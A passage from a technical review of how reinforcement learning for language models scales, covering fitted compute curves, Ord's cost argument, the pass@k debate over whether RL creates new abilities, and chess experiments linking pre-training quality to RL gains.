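Longer answers and larger batches both slow a run at first. According to the fitted curves, the standard run makes 93% of its eventual gain in the first 10,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer answers makes only 44% of its gain in that time but gains more in the end. A developer who compared the two early would choose the setup with the lower final performance. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute that model used, which suggests that the returns to RL depend heavily on the model it starts from.

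### Dividing the sampling budget

A developer also has to decide how to spend a given budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, define the budget as the total number of answers the model samples during training:

C = B_p × n × M,

where B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of answers per problem and M is the number of updates. (B_p has nothing to do with the B in ScaleRL's curve.) With about a million answers to spend and 32 problems per batch, a developer could sample 8 answers per problem and make 4,096 updates, or sample 512 and make 64.

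The team used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare such splits on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They built an easy set of problems, which one of the models solved 30% to 60% of the time, and a hard set, which it solved at most once in 16 attempts.

The best number of answers per problem, n, rose with the budget and then levelled off. Training with small groups of answers improved results quickly but plateaued early, while larger groups kept improving them for longer. On the easy set, the best n levelled off at around 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better.

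On the hard set it levelled off at a smaller n. This is surprising, because large groups are much more likely to include a correct answer to a hard problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues explain that very large groups spend most of their compute on problems the model still fails to solve, while smaller groups allow more updates on the problems where it has begun to succeed.

The best split also depends on the aim. On hard problems, larger groups did more to increase pass@4, while on easy problems they did more to increase the share of problems with all four answers correct.

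An update that helps with one problem can hurt another. Without this interference, the theory would favour small groups and many updates. Even on the easy set, some problems ended training with a pass rate near zero. With the same compute, groups of 128 spread the gains more evenly than groups of 8. The number of problems per batch mattered much less. On the easy set, changing it moved the final score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing the group size.

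Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL experiments seem to contradict this, because groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 answers gave nearly the same curves. But those groups are small compared with the largest in the *IsoCompute Playbook*, which tested groups of 8 to 2,048. Khatri and colleagues also held the total batch fixed, so larger groups meant fewer problems per batch.

Sampling more answers per problem does not make up for having too few problems. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues cut the easy set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size (the number of answers sampled per problem) fell from 512 to 256. With larger groups, the model overfitted to the few problems it kept training on and got worse on new ones.

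### How far a fitted curve can be trusted

ScaleRL also depends on a fixed set of problems. More compute meant more passes over the same 52,000 or so problems, and the validation problems came from the same source, so the curve predicts how well a model will do on new problems like those it trained on. Nearly all the training problems were mathematics, although one run that added programming problems followed the formula in both subjects.

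Khatri and colleagues saw AIME scores rise along with the validation pass rate. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the validation pass rate was still climbing, so a developer who watched only the validation curve would have missed the plateau.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested such forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts held up well for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

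They also compared the S-curve with a simpler straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two were often almost indistinguishable during the first 200 updates. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off like the S-curve. A modest change in the training data therefore changed the shape of the curve, even with the same base model and algorithm.

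A short stretch of an S-curve looks straight, so a good fit over a limited range gives little information about the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that its runs were too short to determine A, and measures a local slope instead. Meta has reported that pass@1 and pass@16 for its model Muse Spark rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Those scores come from the training problems, and the linear trend can't continue indefinitely because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

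### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

In late 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance so little that companies would soon be unable to afford much more progress from it. He started with a later version of OpenAI's o1 chart that marks relative amounts of compute. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or roughly 30 points per tenfold increase. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points per tenfold increase.

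Ord rounds this to half the slope. RL compute then needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute for the same gain, so 10,000 times the RL compute raises the score as much as 100 times the test-time compute. He checked the figure against a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor. It shows the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold across the two models. He also found that o3, with about ten times as much RL as o1, matched its scores using about a third of the tokens. This fits the ratio, because 3 is roughly the square root of 10.

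To compare RL with pre-training, Ord used two earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Doubling the number of tenfold increases again, from three to six, means RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one such jump, which he calls "breathtakingly inefficient scaling".

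| Increase in pre-training compute | Equivalent increase in test-time compute | Equivalent increase in RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| | 3× | 10× |
| | 100× | 10,000× |
| 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

Scaling RL nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, Ord says, because companies started with so little RL. If RL compute equals 1% of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 and that other leading companies were close. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further RL scaling required large increases in total compute.

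### How well his figures hold up

The factor of 10,000 depends on rounding. Without rounding, the o1 panel implies that RL compute would have to grow about 4,000-fold to raise the score from 20% to 80%, and the o3 chart implies about 7,000-fold. Both increases are still enormous, so RL scales poorly even on these figures.

A bigger problem is that the slope depends on the RL recipe. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as plain GRPO's on comparable tests. If a better recipe doubled the slope in Ord's chart, RL would match test-time compute, and his factor of 10,000 would shrink to about 100. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs, and that much of the effort since o3 has gone into new subjects rather than further gains in mathematics and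 coding.

Epoch AI advises caution about the 10,000 figure but doesn't propose a replacement. It acknowledges that ScaleRL ran at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's recipe was closer to GRPO or to ScaleRL, so the possible improvement is also uncertain. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that test-time compute is often the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve given enough of it.

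Fitting ScaleRL's formula to Ord's o3 figures, with a start of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, gives a B of about 0.33. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain would take roughly 600,000 times the compute, compared with about ten times in ScaleRL's standard run. The tests and models are different, but a gap this wide suggests that the two curves describe different processes. ScaleRL's models trained on a fixed set of problems until they had little left to learn from it. OpenAI may have kept adding harder problems and longer answers, which would join several short S-curves into one long, gentle rise. OpenAI hasn't published its recipe, so this is a guess.

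If it is right, Ord's slope measures how fast one company improved its whole RL setup while also using more compute, and another company could do better or worse. But ScaleRL implies that adding compute to a fixed setup eventually gives returns below Ord's straight line, because the model reaches a ceiling. Longer answers, larger batches and a stronger starting model raised that ceiling.

The millionfold estimate is much weaker than the comparison with test-time compute because it multiplies one rough conversion by another. Ord calls the estimate an educated guess. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as test-time compute, instead of twice as many, it would fall from 1,000,000 to about 32,000.

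Ord also links the poor returns to how little RL learns from each answer. He estimates that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction. If that ratio stayed constant, RL would need a fixed multiple of the compute to reach any given point, which would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The ratio would have to fall during training to flatten the curve. Longer answers could cause this, because the model still gets only one score for each. If answer length grew in proportion to the number of answers so far, 100 times the compute would produce only 10 times as many answers, which could halve the slope.

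His point about cost doesn't depend on any of these slopes. When RL accounts for half of the training bill, increasing RL tenfold multiplies the total bill by 5.5, whether it adds 16 points or 30. If SemiAnalysis's estimates are right, RL accounts for more than half of the largest companies' training bills in 2026.

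## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki describes RL as a way to bring out abilities that the pre-trained model already has. If he is right, pre-training limits what RL can achieve, and RL mostly makes the model more reliable. But if RL can also create abilities, it could let the model solve problems that the base model would not solve with more attempts. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, before and after RL.

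### The evidence that RL only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, the models were mainly Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, with no worked examples.

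With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained counterpart at k = 128. In one comparison, an RL-trained model led by nearly 30% at k = 1 but fell behind as k increased.

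After RL, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate was near 100% on more Minerva problems and around 10% or 20% on fewer, but there were also more problems it never solved. On AIME, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the RL-trained model could.

When k is large, the base model might reach correct answers by guessing. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model produced valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME, it did so for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. The RL-trained model did no better, with 23 of 25 on GSM8K and four of six on AIME.

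They also claim, with less support, that all the reasoning paths of the RL-trained models already exist in the base models. They tested this on only two AIME problems, which is too few to establish a claim about all reasoning paths. For each problem, they took 16 of the RL-trained model's answers and found that the base model gave them about the same probability as its own more typical answers.

Changing the RL algorithm made little difference. With six popular algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt score on new problems stayed 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Over one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when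 both models were given many attempts. The team left open whether much more RL would change the result.

Distillation, in which a model trains on answers written by a stronger model, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning clearly beat its base model at every k. This is probably because the stronger model's answers can contain methods the smaller one would never have tried, while RL trains a model only on its own attempts.

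### The theoretical limit

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) formally proves this last point. If the base model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, it never writes that answer, so the checker never rewards it and no update makes it more likely. RL therefore can't add correct answers that the base model could never produce, and with unlimited attempts, the RL-trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's.

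The theorem never strictly applies, because a language model gives every possible token a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and introduce a cutoff, such as 1 in 10,000, below which an answer is practically out of reach. They show that answers below the cutoff stay improbable if RL keeps the model close to the base model and explores little. Longer or more exploratory training could still raise an answer's probability above the cutoff.

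Their model of an ideal RL update is

π(y) ∝ q(y) × e^(β × R(y)),

where q(y) is the probability the base model gives to answer y, π(y) is the probability after RL, R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets how hard the training pushes. If the base model solves the problem with probability c, the trained model solves it with probability

e^β × c / (1 − c + e^β × c).

With c = 1% and e^β = 100, the success rate rises to about 50%. Training here only sharpens the model's existing distribution, because every correct answer becomes more probable by the same factor and their relative probabilities stay the same.

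According to a later revision of the paper, pass@k can't fall at any k under this update, so sharpening alone doesn't explain why the base models do better at large k. A more likely cause is interference between problems, which Cheng, Xie and colleagues saw in their *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments. The revision also gives a counterexample to the original paper's claim that RL always makes a model's output less varied. If a wrong answer has a probability of 90% and the right one 10%, moving both to 50% makes the output more varied.

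### Tasks the base model rarely solves

The best-known opposing result in 2025 was *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues, who ran RL for much longer than usual on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. According to Wu and colleagues, *ProRL* argued that earlier studies had concentrated on subjects such as mathematics, on which base models may already have been trained too heavily. *ProRL* reported large gains even at high k on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles and other tasks.

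Wu and colleagues retested the ProRL model with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The two papers share several authors, including Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi. They first corrected for formatting, because the base model often wrote answers in a form the checker rejected, while ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data and mostly used the expected form. The scores below are percentages after this correction.

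| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest k | Base, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0.0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
| Dice probabilities | 0.0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Family relationships | 14.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100 | 88.0 |
| Power functions | 46.5 | 62.4 | 1,024 | 100 | 90.1 |

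Boxnet is the best evidence here for new ability, because the RL-trained model still leads the base model by about 15 points after 16,384 attempts. On graph colouring, the base model would have seemed incapable after a couple of attempts, but it solved nine in ten puzzles when given 4,096. On the last two tasks, RL left the model unable to solve some problems it could previously solve.

They also counted questions gained and lost on a wider set of benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, language and factual recall, using 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question.

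| RL-trained model | Solved before and after RL | Solved only after | Solved only before | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

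Losses outnumber gains for every model, which supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion. But the net loss is under 4% of the questions for ProRL and under 2% for the others. Some of the changes must also be due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts could easily fail to solve it in a second test.

Longer training can increase the number of problems a model loses the ability to solve. Wu and colleagues tracked another RL run, which trained ProRL's base model with the DAPO algorithm. After 30 updates, the model solved 13 olympiad problems that the base model couldn't, but failed 22 that the base model had solved. After 300 updates, it had gained only 5 problems and lost 61, and its pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. ProRL's gains therefore can't come from the length of training alone. The choice of tasks and the training recipe probably matter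 too.

### Building new skills from old ones

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, point to further evidence from artificial tasks that pre-training barely covers. (Xiang Yue is a different researcher from Yang Yue, who led the pass@k study.) Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models to combine simple functions, and the models then handled unseen combinations that the base model could not. For example, a base model might be able to reverse a word and to double each letter, but fail to do one after the other. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported that RL produced new strategies on difficult families of problems.

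*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that such results occur because RL makes a model better at small steps it can already do, so it can then combine them into long solutions that were absent from the base model.

RL can in practice give a model a new ability just by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) is about 0.5%. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time and its pass@128 is almost 100%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to judge ability by single steps or by whole problems.

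Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for ProRL's gains. Colouring a graph takes many small assignments, and the base model may get most of them right while rarely completing a full solution. This is a hypothesis, and they haven't measured how reliable the individual steps are.

### An experiment with known training data

In all the studies of existing models, it is hard to say whether an ability was new, because nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data the base models were pre-trained on. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by pre-training their own small models on data they generated themselves.

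Each problem starts as a graph of quantities linked by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the number of these operations sets the difficulty. A template turns the graph into a story about, for example, animals in zoos or schools in cities. In one problem, a city has 22 schools. From facts about two other cities, the model must infer that 16 of the 22 are medical schools and that there are two more elementary schools than high schools. If x is the number of high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2.

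A program converted each written solution back into a graph and checked the value of each step, and the quantities that step depended on, against the correct solution. A solution counted only if every step and the final answer were right, so a model was very unlikely to pass by guessing, even with 128 attempts.

The models had 100 million parameters and were pre-trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then trained them with the RL algorithm GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They tested the resulting models on three groups of problems.

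- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised the single-attempt score but never pass@128, whichever range it used.
- On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, RL on that same range raised pass@128.
- On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, RL on the 11–14 range again raised pass@128, although neither pre-training nor RL had included problems that long.

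The largest rise in pass@128 was 42%. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce such gains. Zhang and colleagues call the range between them the model's "edge of competence". They think it reconciles the two sides, because Yue and colleagues tested subjects that pre-training already covered well, while the studies of artificial tasks tested subjects that it did not cover well.

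The first result is limited evidence, because the base model's pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations was already close to its maximum, which left RL almost no room to improve it. The result on 15 to 20 operations is much stronger evidence, because the model had to build longer chains of reasoning than any it had trained on.

The hardest training problems probably didn't help because, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. Zhang and colleagues use groups of six answers per problem in their compute comparison. At that size, if the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, all six answers will be wrong 99.94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves.

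*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to existing models. It agrees that standard RL stalls on unsolved problems, because the problems that most need new reasoning produce no reward, but argues that a curriculum can expand the range of problems a model can solve. It tests whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solved, given the same large number of attempts. The dispute is therefore partly about which problems the model trains on, and Yue and colleagues' results may not apply to RL that keeps adjusting the difficulty.

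### How much pre-training must supply

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the RL fixed and varied the pre-training. The pre-training data included problems with 2 to 20 operations set in one kind of story, context A. For another kind, context B, it included only the simplest problems, those with two operations, and the team varied the number of these problems. RL then used problems of all lengths, split equally between the two contexts.

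When context B made up none of the pre-training data, or only 0.1%, RL failed to transfer the model's skill to that context. With 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The model needed some exposure to the new context before RL, but that exposure didn't have to include difficult problems.

The team also compared the graphs of the model's correct solutions in context B with those it had seen in context A. On short problems, the model mostly reused familiar structures. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, it produced more new structures, especially when pre-training had included enough of context B. This goes against the idea that RL only makes the model repeat complete solutions it has already learned.

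### Dividing compute between mid-training and RL

The third experiment asked how to split a fixed budget between mid-training and RL. To compare them, Zhang and colleagues expressed the cost of RL in training tokens:

T_RL ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L.

Here N is the number of RL samples, r is the number of answers to each (6), and L is the total length (2,048 tokens). The factor 5/3 matches the usual estimate of compute. Training on a token takes about 6 operations per parameter. RL adds about 2 to generate the token and, in versions that penalise drift from the original model, about 2 more to run that model on it, for a total of about 10, or 5/3 as many. Under this formula, one RL sample uses about as much compute as mid-training on 20,000 tokens.

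The total budget T is then split by a fraction β (a different quantity from the β in Wu and colleagues' formula):

T_mid = (1 − β) × T and T_RL = β × T.

The team compared mid-training alone and RL alone with mixtures in which RL took 20%, 50% or 80% of the budget. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. Giving RL 20% of the budget produced the best single-attempt score on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while giving it 80% worked best on the hardest problems.

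Even with equal compute, though, mid-training gives the model more information than RL does. The model trains on complete solutions in mid-training, while in RL it only gets feedback on how well its own attempts did. Some of mid-training's advantage may come from those solutions, which a developer wouldn't have for problems that nobody has solved.

The usual reward checks only the final answer, so it also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried rewards that also scored the intermediate steps, and one given only if every step was correct. Rewarding the steps raised the single-attempt score on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4% to 5%. Scoring steps is easy when a program can check each one, but most real reasoning has no such checker.

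### From small models to frontier models

These experiments are good evidence of cause and effect, because the team changed one stage at a time and kept the training and test problems separate. But the models are 320 times smaller than Olmo 3 Think, and arithmetic stories are a narrow test, so the exact thresholds almost certainly won't carry over to larger models and other tasks.

The 1% figure, for example, means 100 million tokens in this experiment but 55 billion in Olmo 3's pre-training, if it is a share of tokens. Few specialised subjects have that much text. The absolute number of examples or how well the model has learned the basic skill may matter instead of the share, and the experiment can't show which of the three it is.

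The edge of competence also depends on how much compute a developer uses per problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of six answers has a 0.6% chance of containing a correct one, while a group of 512 has a 40% chance. A large company can therefore train a model on problems too hard for a small experiment, but each problem takes much more compute.

The general pattern is more likely to hold at scale, since RL that learns only from successes needs some successes, however large the model. A frontier model has also seen far more basic skills in pre-training, so it has more to combine. But real problems don't vary in difficulty along a single scale. A research problem may require ten routine steps and one new idea, and counting operations is little help in predicting whether RL can find the idea.

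Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the earlier disagreement is also hard to test on existing models. Researchers can measure how often a base model solves a problem, but not how thoroughly a private training set covered that problem. If they infer good coverage from RL's failure to raise pass@128, the argument becomes circular.

None of these studies examines RL at the scale the largest companies now use, with training across many subjects and on tasks that last for hours. Yue and colleagues suggest larger-scale RL and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways to overcome the limit they found.

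### What pass@k can settle

Pass@k at large k is a reasonable test of whether a model has some chance of solving a problem, because a single attempt would miss abilities that appear only occasionally. In most cases where Yue and colleagues found the base model overtaking the version trained with reinforcement learning, it did so at a practical value of k. But k has no natural upper limit, and they concede that if it were astronomically large, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution.

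Guessing is a problem at much smaller values of k, the number of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 12% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Real models don't guess uniformly, but this calculation shows why checking only the final answer becomes risky as k grows. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and Wu and colleagues note that RL looks better on that measure. Yue and colleagues saw the same reversal on programming tests, which are harder to pass by luck, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

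A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. Any claim that RL solved something "impossible" for the base model should therefore include the number of attempts the base model had.

Pass@k also doesn't measure how useful an ability is. On graph colouring, the base model and ProRL differ by only ten points at pass@4,096, but by 88 points on the first attempt. Repeated sampling could make up for much of that difference, but only with a way to recognise the correct solution. On tasks without a checker, extra attempts can't replace the first-attempt accuracy that RL provides.

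On tasks where an RL-trained model solves more problems than its base model with one attempt but fewer with 128, the extra attempts help the base model more, whether the gain is measured in percentage points, ratios or odds. RL and independent repeated attempts therefore partly substitute for each other on these tasks, and their gains don't compound. This finding doesn't extend to longer reasoning within a single attempt, where RL can change how the model uses the extra tokens.

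## How the quality of pre-training changes what reinforcement learning returns

RL learns from attempts that succeed, and a better base model succeeds more often, so we might expect the gains from pre-training and RL to compound. Testing this requires applying the same RL to several base models that differ only in their pre-training, which is very expensive with large language models. In July 2026, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reported such a test on small models that play chess.

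### The whole pipeline in chess

The team replaced text with chess moves. Four tokens describe each move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it goes to, and a flag for special cases such as castling. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. The team trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in human games, drawn from a 54-billion-token collection of games from the website Lichess.

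Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to reason in moves by writing out several possible continuations of the game in turn before choosing one. RL used the GRPO algorithm on chess puzzles, with eight attempts per puzzle and a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

They ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, each pre-trained for various lengths of time. Across the 36 runs, model size and the amount of pre-training varied, while the training recipe after pre-training stayed the same.

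### A law with two terms

The team fitted all 36 runs with one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20).

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles the model solves on the first attempt. L is the model's pre-training loss, N is its number of parameters, T is its number of pre-training tokens, and C is the RL compute in FLOPs.

- f(L) is the score after 10^20 FLOPs of RL, the reference point that the 20 in the formula stands for. The fitted version is 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L), so a lower loss gives a higher score.
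- g(N, T) is the slope, the amount that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds to the score. It rises in a straight line with the logarithms of N and T.

Pre-training and RL can compound through the slope, the number of percentage points a model gains from each tenfold increase in RL compute. In refits that each left out one model size, ten times as many pre-training tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4. If two models of the same size both get 100 times more RL compute, the one pre-trained on ten times as many tokens gains 3 to 4 points more.

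The chess study also fitted a formula for the score before RL, 14.62 × 10^(−4.30 × L). Combining the two formulas gives a version of the four-score test described earlier, here for three example losses.

| Pre-training loss | Before RL | After 10^20 FLOPs of RL | Gain in points | Success rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6.3% | 14.2% | 8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 10.4% | 24.2% | 14 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
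| 0.45 | 17.0% | 43.1% | 26 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

The same RL adds more than three times as many percentage points to the success rate of the best base model as to that of the worst. The gain in odds is also larger for better base models. But RL multiplies the success rate by about the same factor for all of them. The formula for the score before RL fits only loosely, so the small differences in the ratio column mean little.

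### Start, speed or ceiling

The slope of performance against RL compute differs between models, so better pre-training does more than raise the starting point. A steeper slope can mean that a model gains more in total, or that it needs less compute to make its gain. Suppose two models need the same RL compute to make half of their total gain, but one gains 20 points in all and the other gains 40. The second gains points twice as fast throughout, but only because its total gain is twice as large.

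The joint law has no term for a ceiling, so it can't separate the two. The team therefore also fitted the S-curve from ScaleRL, but only to the ten runs with 20-million-parameter models, because only those had begun to level off. Larger models would have needed roughly ten times as much RL compute per run. The estimated ceilings for the ten runs ranged from 12% to 47% on a wider set of puzzles, and a linear fit to pre-training loss explained 90% of the variation.

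On this evidence, better pre-training raises both a model's performance before RL and the ceiling it can reach with RL. It is unclear whether it also gets a model to its ceiling sooner. The ceiling result comes from ten runs at one tiny model size, though the ScaleRL experiments are consistent with it. Khatri and colleagues estimated in those experiments that Llama 4 Scout's ceiling was ten points above that of the 8-billion-parameter model. That comparison is less controlled, because the two models differ in architecture and training data as well as size. Some of the ten-point gap may also have existed before RL started.

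The chess results suggest why the ceiling moves. The team tracked how likely one 50-million-parameter model was to choose each legal move over the course of RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely. Better pre-training presumably makes the correct move likely in more positions, so RL has more correct moves to reinforce and fewer wrong ones.

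*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) used RL to train existing language models on chess and attributed their limits to a weak grasp of the game, which RL alone may not be able to overcome.

### Splitting a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between pre-training and RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the RL share that gave a 20-million-parameter model its best measured first-attempt score rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. The paper then used the fitted law to predict scores for hypothetical recipes, trying about 400 splits at each budget. The predicted best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model did.

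RL's share of compute rises because pre-training has diminishing returns. A developer who switches to RL early gives up more improvement from pre-training than RL would provide. Once the base model is good, further pre-training lowers the loss only slightly, and the same compute improves the model more when used for RL.

At the best split of compute between pre-training and RL, an extra FLOP adds the same amount to the score in either stage. The ratio of RL to pre-training compute then equals the ratio of the score gains from adding 1% more compute to each. If the best split gives RL 20% of the compute, 1% more RL compute raises the score a quarter as much as 1% more pre-training compute would. If RL's share is 28%, it raises the score about 40% as much.

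The predicted score is nearly flat around its peak, so developers don't need to find the best split exactly. A wide range of splits comes within half a point of the peak, but that range shifts towards RL as budgets grow.

The results above are for the model's first attempt. On pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct, the larger models gained almost nothing from RL and sometimes got slightly worse, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. The right split of compute between pre-training and RL therefore depends on how people will use the model, and the case for RL is weaker if they can sample many attempts and check them.

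### Why the law can't be stretched to the largest models

Like any straight line fitted to a pass rate, the formula eventually predicts scores above 100%. The slope term causes this. The first term gives a score of 68% at a loss of about 0.41, the lowest the team thinks any chess model could reach.

The slope shrinks as a model approaches its ceiling, and strong models get there first. On the easiest puzzles, the models with 200 million and 680 million parameters were nearly at their ceiling, and their fitted slopes were low. A test that is too easy can therefore make compounding seem to disappear or even reverse, even if the stronger models are still improving on harder problems. The same would happen if someone applied the law to a frontier model on a test that the model has almost solved.

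The law's errors also grow towards the top of its range. When the team left out all the runs of one size and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest. The simulated compute budgets stop at 10^21 FLOPs, about a five-hundredth of what DeepMind used to train Gopher.

Chess models also improve faster with pre-training compute than language models do. Under the fit to the chess models, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 16 times the compute, compared with about 90 times under DeepMind's scaling law for text. The best split depends on how quickly pre-training lowers the loss, so the 20% to 28% figures shouldn't be applied to language models.

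The general pattern may carry over better. The team pre-trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and took 14 versions from different points during pre-training. It gave each version the same fine-tuning and the same RL on maths problems. Versions with a lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pre-training again improved faster. But the team tested only one model size in one subject, and it presents the results as early evidence.

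### Why Qwen responded to RL and Llama didn't

A low loss on general text doesn't guarantee that a model is ready for RL. In 2025, many researchers found that RL worked well on Alibaba's Qwen models and badly on Meta's Llama models. *OctoThinker* applied the same RL on maths problems to the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Qwen improved a lot on both easy and hard tests. Llama barely improved and got worse on GSM8K. It tended to write an empty answer box first and then repeat itself until it hit the length limit.

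The team then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different kinds of data and repeated the RL each time.

- One high-quality set of mathematical web pages produced large gains from RL. Another set, FineMath-4plus, produced only marginal ones, and the empty boxes and repetition came back.
- Adding long worked solutions increased the gains further but made the RL unstable, with sudden drops in performance.
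- Adding short worked solutions didn't help until the mix also included about 1% of general instructions and replies.

With a much longer mid-training of 220 billion tokens, Llama matched Qwen models of the same size after RL.

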